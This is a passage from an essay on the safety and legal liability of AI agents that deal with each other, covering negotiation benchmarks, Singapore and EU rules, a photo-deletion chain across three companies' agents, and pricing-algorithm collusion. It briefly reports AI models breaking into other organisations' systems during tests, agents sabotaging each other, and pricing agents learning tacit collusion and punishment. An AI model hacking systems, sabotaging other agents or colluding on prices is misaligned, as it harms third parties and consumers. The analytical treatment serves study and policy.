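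Overspending had become much rarer. When no acceptable deal existed, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other did so in about one case in 600. Three models still broke a price limit or another basic negotiation rule in 1 to 2% of episodes. Nearly all the models closed well over 90% of possible deals.

Claude Opus 4.6 won 69% of the available gain (the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's), while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro won 52%. Doubao closed slightly more deals, so a deployer that counted only completed deals would have preferred it.

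In one version of the test, small differences added up because the models traded over a series of periods, paying running costs and carrying their cash forward. The five strongest finished with $380 to $443 and never went bankrupt. xAI's Grok 4.20 finished with $110 on average and went bankrupt in one session out of four. GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half its sessions, so the strongest model ended with roughly 21 times as much money as the weakest. That ratio is so high largely because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, included for comparison. A deployer choosing among the top five would have little reason to worry about the gap, but one that kept an old, cheap model in service might lose its business.

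Zhang and colleagues also found that agents were sensitive to tone. Every model did worse when the counterpart's messages contained honest clues to its attitude, even though those clues should have helped. Friendly messages led agents to concede too much, and pressure made them behave erratically. The other side can therefore influence an agent without changing its offer, and a deployer that tests its agent with bland messages would miss this.

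TERMS-Bench is better for comparing models than for studying how two of them affect each other, because its simulated counterpart follows the same rules whichever model it faces. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained with each other over supply contracts. They reached agreement 98 to 99% of the time, after about three rounds on average. But slow agreement left both sides worse off, with only about two-thirds of the possible gain remaining once the researchers penalized delay. A tournament described in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-derived models into a market with rule-based and specially trained negotiators, which is probably closer to the mix a deployer's agent will meet.

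### One bargain in numbers

An agent can follow all its instructions and still lose its user money. This example takes its prices from *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models run online shops for a simulated year. A supplier, Ridge Express, quotes ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75. The supplier will not sell below ¥101.27, but the shop's agent is never given that figure.

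In the benchmark, the supplier follows fixed rules. Suppose instead that it uses an agent told to get as much as possible and never go below ¥101.27. The shop's owner tells her own agent to buy 100 units at least 20% below the market price, so it may pay up to ¥159.80. Her agent accepts the opening quote, which is 25% below the market price, and both agents have followed their instructions.

But suppose the shop also spends ¥55 per unit on delivery, commission and returns, and the owner forgot to allow for it. At a purchase price of *P*, the shop earns 199.75 − 55 − *P*, or 144.75 − *P*, on each unit. The supplier earns *P* − 101.27. Together they gain ¥43.48 per unit at any price, and the price only affects how they divide it.

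| Price per unit | Shop's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| ¥149.81 (the opening quote) | −¥5.06 | ¥48.54 |
| ¥144.00 | ¥0.75 | ¥42.73 |
| ¥123.01 (an even split) | ¥21.74 | ¥21.74 |
| No deal | ¥0 | ¥0 |

At the opening quote, the shop loses ¥506 on the order because the owner set her agent's limit too high. Neither the supplier nor the developer of either agent could have corrected the limit, since they did not know her costs. If she lowers it to ¥144.75, her agent can no longer buy at a loss, but it may still agree to ¥144.00, which would give the supplier nearly all the gain from the deal.

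### Singapore: the deployer remains accountable

Singapore has the most detailed official guidance for deployers of agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body responsible for the digital economy, published the current version, 1.5, in May and updated it in June. Most of the framework's recommendations are steps that organisations "should consider", but it is firmer that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do, even when other companies supply the model and the tools.

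A deployer should first decide whether the task suits an agent, given how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. The deployer should then give the agent only the access the task requires and have a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits built into the system over limits written in the agent's instructions. For a purchasing agent, the payment system could reject anything over budget. This control would have stopped every overspend in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, whichever model the buyer used.

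People should approve important or irreversible actions, including payments, and users may want to set their own approval threshold for purchases. Approvers can start agreeing to everything out of habit, so IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject an action and how quickly they respond. Agents need testing repeatedly, both individually and together, across their whole workflow and in realistic conditions. After a gradual launch, the deployer should keep logs, watch for odd behaviour and review the system when the model, the tools or the business changes. The deployer must also judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

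A company that did all this would have most of what a safety case needs: a defined scope, evidence and a decision about what is safe enough. It would lack the independent reviewer Buhl and colleagues expect, because the framework does not require a deployer to submit its reasoning to anyone.

The framework covers three kinds of interaction harm, which are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It warns that outcomes become harder to test when agents cross organisational boundaries and a deployer cannot inspect the other system. Its remedies mostly concern the deployer's own suppliers. A deployer can ask a supplier for contract terms on performance and security, demand to know how the supplier's agent handles data, and choose another supplier if the answers are poor. It has no comparable influence over the agent on the other side of a negotiation, because somebody else deploys that agent.

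In one of the framework's case studies, the drug maker MSD confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's platform by default, because their behavior across platforms may not have been thoroughly tested. This policy is sensible for an agent that drafts documents, but an agent that buys from strangers has to leave the platform.

Singapore is working on part of the problem. In October 2026 it released a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). On November 4, the minister Jasmin Lau told Parliament that trust in an agent depends on who it is, what it may do and who is accountable for it, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The country's financial regulator is developing a system that would verify an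 agent's identity and authority before a transaction and record its actions. A national registry of agents is still only a possibility. With verification, a deployer would know whose agent it was dealing with and whether that agent could commit its owner to a deal, but not how the agent bargains.

### The EU: binding duties for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education and some essential services. An agent that sets the price of a person's health insurance could count as high-risk, while one that negotiates the price of laptops ordinarily would not.

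Those duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone the Annex III rules by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. The duties themselves remain in the Act. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only bought itself more time.

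The Act puts most of the burden on the "provider", roughly the developer of the finished system. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties cover proper operation and largely presuppose that the provider has already argued that the system is safe.

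Article 25 covers the chain of companies behind a system. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Mills (2026) also stresses this point in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A company therefore cannot buy a general shopping agent, set it to pricing health insurance and leave the safety argument to the original developer. The article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs. As in Singapore, these obligations connect companies that contribute to the same system, and two systems that negotiate with each other are not part of one chain.

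The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026. They require, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This helps a person haggling with a shop's agent, but does little for someone whose own agent haggles for them.

The deployer's duties do not apply to consumers, since the Act does not count a person using AI for private purposes as a deployer. If someone sends an agent to buy a used car from a dealer's agent, the buyer has no duty to argue that the arrangement is safe. The dealer probably has none either, because selling cars is not on the Act's high-risk list.

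### How far a deployer's control reaches

Even if it has no legal duty to do so, a deployer can prevent many of the failures in these experiments without knowing how the model works. It can cap payments to stop overspending and limit the number of rounds to end deadlocks. A deployer willing to pay $1,200 can tell its agent that the budget is $1,000, so that the agent can't reveal the higher figure when the seller asks.

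A trial with real people supports the view that such figures matter. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week, with no human intervention once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants who had told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more on average, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set. Once the researchers controlled for those prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect.

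Project Deal also shows that a deployer may know little about its own results. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it secretly gave about half the participants Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Opus 4.5 that the others had. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

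The participants did not notice the gap between the two models' deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The participants were volunteers from a single company, and both models were Anthropic's, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. But the owner of a safety case has to notice when it is failing, and these deployers could not tell even though they saw every deal.

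Testing an agent before deployment would help a large company more than a small one. Suppose a shop tries DeepSeek-R1 in 100 practice negotiations under the conditions Zhu and colleagues used. At an overspending rate of 1.69%, it has about an 18% chance of seeing no overspending. A bank could run 10,000 negotiations and measure the rate well, but a household would run none. The company that offers a shopping agent is better placed than the consumer to set default limits and test them. A marketplace could also require minimum safeguards from both sides.

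A deployer that judges its agent by profit may also overlook how often the agent is cheated. In E-Commerce Bench, 152 of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of the 18 models tested, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 on average, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at bargaining and at avoiding fraud, but its profits were middling. A shop owner who looked only at the final balance would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps rightly if the business can absorb the losses.

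The deployer's self-interest protects only its own side. If a seller's agent gets the buyer's agent to reveal its budget and then charges close to that amount, it is working well for the seller. The seller would have little reason to list this as a hazard in a safety case, and the buyer could not read the seller's instructions to find out whether the agent was meant to do it.

### Hard bargaining and harm

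A safety case that counted every disappointing price as harm would make bargaining impossible, because a better price for the buyer is a worse one for the seller. In the Ridge Express example, any price between ¥101.27 and ¥144.75 leaves both businesses better off than no deal. The shop does poorly at ¥144.00, but its owner can look for another supplier or use a better agent next time. The developer, the supplier and the state have no obvious reason to guarantee her a better deal.

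Buying over budget is different because the user never authorised it. The deployer should have to show that its agent cannot do this, which is fairly easy with a control outside the model. A safety case should also cover fraud, threats and harm to people outside the negotiation. For these harms, each deployer should answer for what its agent does to others as well as to the deployer itself. Whether the victim of a bad deal can recover the money is a separate question of liability.

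Small, repeated losses are harder to classify. Paying 2% too much for one item is ordinary bad luck, but the models that went bankrupt in TERMS-Bench did so largely by accumulating small errors. A business should therefore argue that its agent is safe over a year of trading, with a limit on total losses as well as on each purchase. If many consumers with cheap agents each pay 2% more to companies with better ones, the total loss could be large even though no household loses enough to investigate. A public authority could measure that loss by comparing prices across many buyers, which no single deployer can do.

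Both sides' safety cases can hold even when their agents miss a deal that would have benefited both businesses. Suppose the shop's owner has corrected her limit to ¥144.75. Her agent offers ¥105 and will not raise its offer, the supplier's agent holds out for ¥149.81, and after 30 rounds both stop, as their owners told them to. Neither agent has exceeded its authority or spent any money, so neither safety case has been violated. But a deal at ¥123.01 would have given each business ¥2,174 on the 100 units. Neither owner can discover this from her own records, because each knows only her own limit.

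## Liability after the harm: a task passed between agents built by three companies

Even if nobody has to argue beforehand that agents will behave safely together, anyone they harm can sue, and the prospect of paying damages should make companies careful. This only works if the injured person can find someone who is legally responsible, which is harder when several companies' agents contributed to the harm.

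Anita Srinivasan described the problem in June 2026 on the blog of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Agent A, built by company X, splits a request into tasks and hands one to agent B, built by company Y. B then calls agent C, built by company Z. Harm results from the combination of agents, not from any one agent's output. No person chose this combination, because A selected B and B selected C while the task was running.

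### How three sensible agents can destroy a photo archive

Srinivasan leaves the harm abstract. To make it concrete, suppose a woman asks A to move her family photographs to cheaper storage.

1. A finds B, which specialises in storage, and passes on the request.
2. B copies the photographs to the new account and checks that every copy is complete.
3. B calls C to remove duplicates from her files.
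4. C searches both accounts, finds two identical copies of every photograph, and deletes the newer ones.
5. B, relying on its earlier check, deletes the originals.

All the photographs are now gone. B deletes an original only after confirming that a copy exists, and C deletes a file only after finding an identical one. Both rules are sensible, and each agent would pass a test if tested alone. All three agents were trying to help the same person, so this is miscoordination rather than conflict.

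The woman's lawyer could try several legal doctrines, and Srinivasan sees difficulties with three of them.

Under the component parts doctrine in product liability law, the company that assembles a product is liable for the whole product, while the supplier of a sound part is usually not liable for what others make with it. Srinivasan points out that this assumes fixed parts, chosen in advance. A car maker selects its brakes long before any accident and can test them in the car, but X never selected B or C. To treat X as the assembler, a court would have to accept that a company assembles a product when its software picks the parts by itself in a few seconds. If the court refuses, there may be no assembler, and Y and Z can each argue that their part was sound.

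Employers are liable for the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, a rule lawyers call *respondeat superior*. Srinivasan argues that the rule fails here because nobody authorised the later links in the chain. That argument may give authorisation too much weight, since courts often hold employers liable for acts they never authorised. The greater obstacle is probably that B resembles an independent contractor more than an employee of X, and an employer is usually not liable for a contractor's wrongs. The rule also requires that the employee did something wrong, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to be negligent.

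The law can also hold several wrongdoers liable for the same injury. Srinivasan thinks this could work in theory, but the woman would need to show what each agent contributed, and most multi-agent systems keep no record of what passes between agents. Even a perfect log would establish only which agent did what. It might show that C deleted the copies at 14:02 and B deleted the originals at 14:03, but Y could still say that its agent had checked for copies, and Z that its agent had left the originals in place. A court could reasonably find Y careless because B did not check again just before deleting, but only after hearing an argument about good engineering.

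### Three ways to divide the bill

Srinivasan wants logs and verifiable identities for agents, and she also wants legislators to decide in advance how to divide liability across such a chain. She suggests three possible rules. Suppose the woman's loss is $9,000, a court assigns 20% of the fault to X, 50% to Y and 30% to Z, and Z is bankrupt.

| Rule | What the woman can collect | Who bears Z's share |
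|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, under which each company owes the full amount | $9,000 from X or Y | X and Y |
| Proportional fault | $1,800 from X and $4,500 from Y | The woman |
| A presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible | Up to $9,000 from X, unless X rebuts the presumption | Probably X |

The presumption against X would probably prevent the most harm, because X would know in advance that it will have to answer for the chain. X can restrict A to agents that X has tested together, or require any storage agent to keep the originals for a month. The presumption would nearly make X the owner of a safety case for the whole chain. But it would not help when two agents meet as buyer and seller, since neither orchestrates the other.

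### California: a company cannot blame its own machine

California's AB 316, codified as Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of the three companies loses this defence. The wording seems to cover all of them, because X, Y and Z each developed an AI system that allegedly caused the harm. The woman's difficulty is that AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of anyone else, so each company can blame another. X can say that B and C did the deleting, Y that it could not have foreseen C searching both accounts, and Z that B should have checked again.

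Business groups feared that the bill would keep out any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators before their vote. The exceptions address this objection, which is fair because a company whose agent had nothing to do with the harm should be able to show it. The Senate clarified the bill's wording in September 2025.

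The committee's analysis also found no case in which the defence that AB 316 forbids had succeeded. Air Canada tried it before a Canadian tribunal, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02. AB 316 rules out a defence that courts would probably have rejected anyway, but it does little for someone whose loss came from three companies' agents at once.

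### The EU: defects that appear only in company

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It counts software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier, so the directive covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a product that is substantially updated may count as new.

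The table applies the main articles to the lost photographs.

| Article | Rule | Effect on the woman's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property and destruction of data, but not data used for professional purposes | Family photographs qualify, and a professional photographer's work does not |
| 7 | In judging whether a product is defective, a court considers the reasonably foreseeable effect on it of other products likely to be used with it | B may be defective if Y should have expected a duplicate remover to delete the copies |
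| 8 | A manufacturer answers for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection | X may or may not answer for B |
| 9 | A claimant with a plausible case can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence | If she sues Y, she can demand Y's logs |
| 10 | The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts presume some of this in certain situations | She need not explain how B works inside |
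| 12 | Companies liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally | She can collect everything from whichever liable company can pay |

Article 7 matters most for interaction harm because it makes foreseeable interaction part of the test of whether a single product is safe. Y therefore cannot defend B merely by showing that B works well alone. The rule covers only products that people can be expected to use together. C clearly qualifies, since B called it. It is much less certain whether a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are "used together" when they haggle.

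The rule about components may discourage developers from restricting which agents theirs can call. Under a recital to the directive (part of its explanatory preamble), a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. If X draws up a list of approved agents and lets A call only those, X has probably consented to the connection and is therefore liable for their defects. A rival that lets its agent call anything on the internet might escape this liability, although a court could still find the rival's agent itself defective for choosing other agents so carelessly. A court would also have to decide whether a choice A makes while running counts as X's consent.

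Article 10 makes proof easier for the claimant. A court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant withholds evidence that it had to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

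Article 9 also lets a defendant obtain evidence from the claimant if the defendant shows a need for it, but the article covers only the parties to the lawsuit. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the woman sues Y alone, she may not get Z's records. A court also cannot order a company to hand over a log that it never kept. If the law requires a product to have logging and the product lacks it, the court presumes that the product is defective, but the law may not require logging in an ordinary storage agent.

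The companies are jointly liable under Article 12 only if the woman establishes that at least two of them are liable. If the court finds B defective but not A or C, Y pays alone. Unlike in California, Y cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to what X or Z did, because Article 13 rules this out for the acts of third parties. If X or Z is also liable under the directive, Y can pay her and then try to recover part of the money from that company.

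The directive also changes the incentive to stay quiet about interaction harm. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is not a defence. Anthropic's published experiments on agents that sabotage each other will make it harder for any developer to argue that such conduct was undiscoverable. Countries may remove this defence for particular types of product.

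The directive does not cover most losses in a negotiation. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial loss. A consumer whose agent overspends or reveals her budget would have to rely on contract law or other national law, as would a shop that accepted a ruinous price.

### The United States: lawsuits in place of rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, and the Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports legal experts' doubts about whether current law can hold creators liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is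 difficult when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, without anyone being liable.

His warning has a factual basis. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) recounts how models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. The White House prefers lawsuits to instructions, but on October 9 its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm.

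Members of Congress have proposed two ways to extend liability. A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules sets him apart from much of his party and the White House.

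Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, who would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help the woman with the photographs, because nobody hacked anything. Trahan's draft might help her, because under strict liability she would not have to show that a company was careless when its agent followed a sensible rule, which is the hardest part of her case. She would presumably still have to show whose model caused the loss.

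Congress could also weaken state law. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covers laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. AB 316 applies equally to companies that only use AI, so it might survive. In early December, Rossini still saw essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026).

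### The Accountability Horizon

All these proposals assume that somebody can fairly bear the responsibility if the law and the records are good enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, no individual or set of individual shares will do. They set four conditions, which they call axioms, for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members of a group:

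- **Attributability:** a member can bear responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given that member's action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and at least one AI agent. It uses a measure of each AI agent's independence called compound autonomy, which is the product of two numbers from 0 to 1. The first, executive autonomy, is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second, epistemic autonomy, is the degree to which the agent forms beliefs independently of that supervisor. *L* is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in these loops, and *n* is the number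 of members in the smallest loop.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − *L*, because each member's prediction depends on agents whose reasoning it cannot see. The loop alone produces these outcomes, so attributability excludes everyone outside it. The foreseeability bound limits each member's share to 1 − *L*, and the shares of all *n* members together to *n*(1 − *L*). Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − *L*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. That threshold is the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

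The photo chain runs one way, from the woman through A and B to C, so the theorem does not apply to it. If she instead moved her photographs in batches, C could report to her after each batch and she could adjust her next instruction to A. That loop would have four members and a threshold of 0.75. In the table, all three agents have the same compound autonomy.

| Compound autonomy | Largest share per member | Largest total | Left unassigned |
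|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) | 36% | 144% | Nothing |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100% | Nothing |
| 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) | 19% | 76% | 24% |

Even the 76% in the last row would do little to help the woman, because the three AI agents account for 57 percentage points of it and she accounts for the other 19. X, Y and Z are not members of the loop, so a court would still need a rule, such as AB 316, that passes responsibility from the software to a company.

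Tibebu and Shemtaga also model a trading firm with eight agents. Its lowest compound autonomy is 0.621, just under the threshold of 0.667 for a loop of three. Raising that autonomy to 0.700 leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They chose these values as illustrations, and they simulated 3,000 groups to test whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real deployments.

### Are the axioms reasonable?

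Attributability and non-vacuity are easy to accept, but the foreseeability bound is much stricter than the law. Suppose a driver runs a red light with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and she does. Under the bound, she can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, but completeness requires somebody to bear the rest. The axioms therefore conflict even without AI or a feedback loop. Courts would hold her fully liable because she should have foreseen that kind of accident, even though it was unlikely.

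The example also undermines the other half of the paper's result, that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. The proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%, but the driver's foresight falls short of that.

The limit on what members can foresee has a separate problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that others cannot predict an outcome because they share little information with the agent. But an agent can form its beliefs alone, act without approval and still do the same thing every time. If C always deletes the newer copy, anyone who has watched it can predict the result with near certainty, however high its autonomy score. The theorem therefore does not show that accountability fails whenever agents are autonomous enough. A narrower conclusion is safe: if the members of a loop cannot predict each other, a rule that limits each member's liability to what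 it can foresee will leave some harm for which no member is liable.

The theorem is about shares that add up to 100%, so it does not cover joint and several liability, under which X, Y and Z could each owe the woman the whole sum. Strict liability also avoids tying a company's payment to how likely the company could have judged the harm to be. Tibebu and Shemtaga largely accept this. They cite joint and several liability as a precedent for the shared arrangements they think necessary above the threshold. They also propose assigning responsibility to coalitions of members, but leave the method to a later paper.

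The companies must again work out how much each of them owes when the one that paid asks the others to contribute. By then the woman has her money, and the companies are better placed than she was to investigate the loss. They were also better placed to agree beforehand on how to divide it.

### Can liability replace a safety case?

Liability has advantages over a safety case made in advance. The California committee's analysis makes the usual case that companies facing possible lawsuits have a financial reason to invest in safety measures, testing and monitoring. They can choose the cheapest precaution without waiting for a regulator to understand their systems. Liability can also cover harms that nobody thought to include in a safety case. The woman can sue over her photographs even if no developer had considered what a duplicate remover might do.

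But the incentive depends on how much a company expects to pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that B, working with other agents, causes $10 million of damage, so the expected damage is $1 million a year. Y could prevent it with an extra check that costs $500,000 a year, so the check is worthwhile.

| Situation | Y's expected payment per year | Does the check pay for Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Y always pays in full | $1,000,000 | Yes |
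| Victims can prove their case 40% of the time | $400,000 | No |
| Y has only $3 million to pay with | $300,000 | No |
| X, Y and Z always pay, and split the cost equally | $333,000 | No |

Better logs would help with the second row. The third is harder, because once a possible judgment exceeds a company's assets, making it larger gives the company no more reason to be careful. The EU directive lets countries set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent, but these would not by themselves make an insolvent company's successors more careful.

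The last row is a problem even when the law works perfectly, because Y would pay the whole cost of the check and get only a third of the benefit. If the three companies split the cost, each would spend about $167,000 to avoid an expected payment of $333,000. But their agents may have interacted without the companies ever dealing with each other.

Small losses weaken the incentive further. The California analysis estimates that one day in court costs the state about $10,500 in staff time. If an interaction between shopping agents costs 100,000 people $20 each, they lose $2 million in total, but no individual has much reason to sue. A collective action might recover the money if somebody notices the pattern.

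Compensation also cannot repair some harms. The directive covers material losses from destroyed data, including the cost of recovering the data, and leaves compensation for distress to national law. If nobody can recover the woman's photographs, a court may find little material loss to compensate, although she would have paid a lot to keep them. Compensation is far less adequate for deaths, and a disaster that killed a thousand people would also bankrupt most companies. Liability is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that AI developers' safety cases are mainly about.

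A duty to make a safety case would also make liability work better. Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product was defective if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. Suppose the EU required X to argue, before release, that A works safely with the agents it can call. If X had not done so, the woman would no longer have to prove that A was defective, though X could try to rebut the presumption. If X had made the argument, she could ask for it under Article 9 and see whether X had considered what happens when two agents each delete what they take to be the spare copy.

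## The regulator must prove harm: pricing algorithms that raise prices together

A shop can let software set its prices without asking anyone's permission. Neither the shop nor the software's developer has to argue beforehand that the program will behave well alongside rivals' programs. If prices end up too high, a competition authority or the shop's customers can sue, but they have to prove that somebody broke the law, because high prices are not illegal in themselves. Proving this is often harder than proving that customers paid too much.

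### Why neither seller cuts its price

Suppose sellers A and B offer similar products that cost $1 per unit to supply. If they competed for a single day, both would charge about $1.47, the price at which neither could earn more by changing its price alone. A company that owned both products would charge about $1.92 for each. The table shows each seller's daily profit from 100 potential customers, using the demand formula from the experiments described below.

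| | B charges $1.92 | B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1.92 | A earns $34, B earns $34 | A earns $12, B earns $37 |
| A charges $1.47 | A earns $37, B earns $12 | A earns $22, B earns $22 |

On any one day, the lower price earns more whatever the other seller does. But A and B compete every day. Suppose both charge $1.92, and B responds to any price cut with a cut of its own, so that both charge $1.47 the next day and return to $1.92 the day after. If A cuts its price, it earns $37 on the first day, $22 on the second and $34 on the third, or $93 in all, compared with $102 if it had stayed at $1.92. A therefore has no reason to cut its price, and by the same reasoning neither does B. Each only has to expect the other's reaction, so they can keep prices high without exchanging messages or promises, which economists call tacit collusion.

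High prices are easier to sustain when competitors detect cuts quickly. If B took a week to notice A's cut, A would gain $3 a day for seven days, and one day of punishment would cost it only $12. If B's program checks A's price every few minutes, A has almost nothing to gain from a cut. At $1.92, about 73 of the 100 customers still buy, each paying 45 cents more than the competitive price, and another 21 who would have bought at $1.47 go without.

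### Programs that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could discover such strategies by trial and error. Each simulated seller used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation. The program usually picks the price with the best score, sometimes tries one at random, and then adjusts that price's score according to the profit it earned. With 15 possible prices and a memory of only the previous period, each program had 3,375 scores to learn. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them how the market worked.

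Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. Across a wide range of settings, two sellers gained on average 70 to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. High prices might only have meant that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. When the researchers set the programs to give much less weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16%, as expected if the threat of punishment was holding prices up.

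Collusion weakened as sellers were added, from 85% of the possible gain with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Older laboratory experiments with people found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, although some newer experiments found more collusion.

The programs took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or eight years at five minutes per period, although prices began to rise much sooner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering fairly quickly. A seller that briefly tested its program against an unfamiliar partner might therefore conclude that the program competes hard.

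German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They also used decisions by brands' headquarters to separate the software's effect from a station's own reasons for adopting it. A working-paper version by Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with competitors nearby. In markets with only two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did.

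That pattern fits an interaction harm, because a study of the first station to adopt the software would have found nothing wrong. A 28% rise would lift a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents, which few drivers would notice. But the researchers could only infer which stations used the software, and higher margins do not show that any stations agreed to raise prices.

### Language models start colluding sooner

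Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents running GPT-4 into the two-seller market from the table and told each one in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. Each agent could see its own sales and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. It could not communicate with its rival, and its instructions did not mention collusion.

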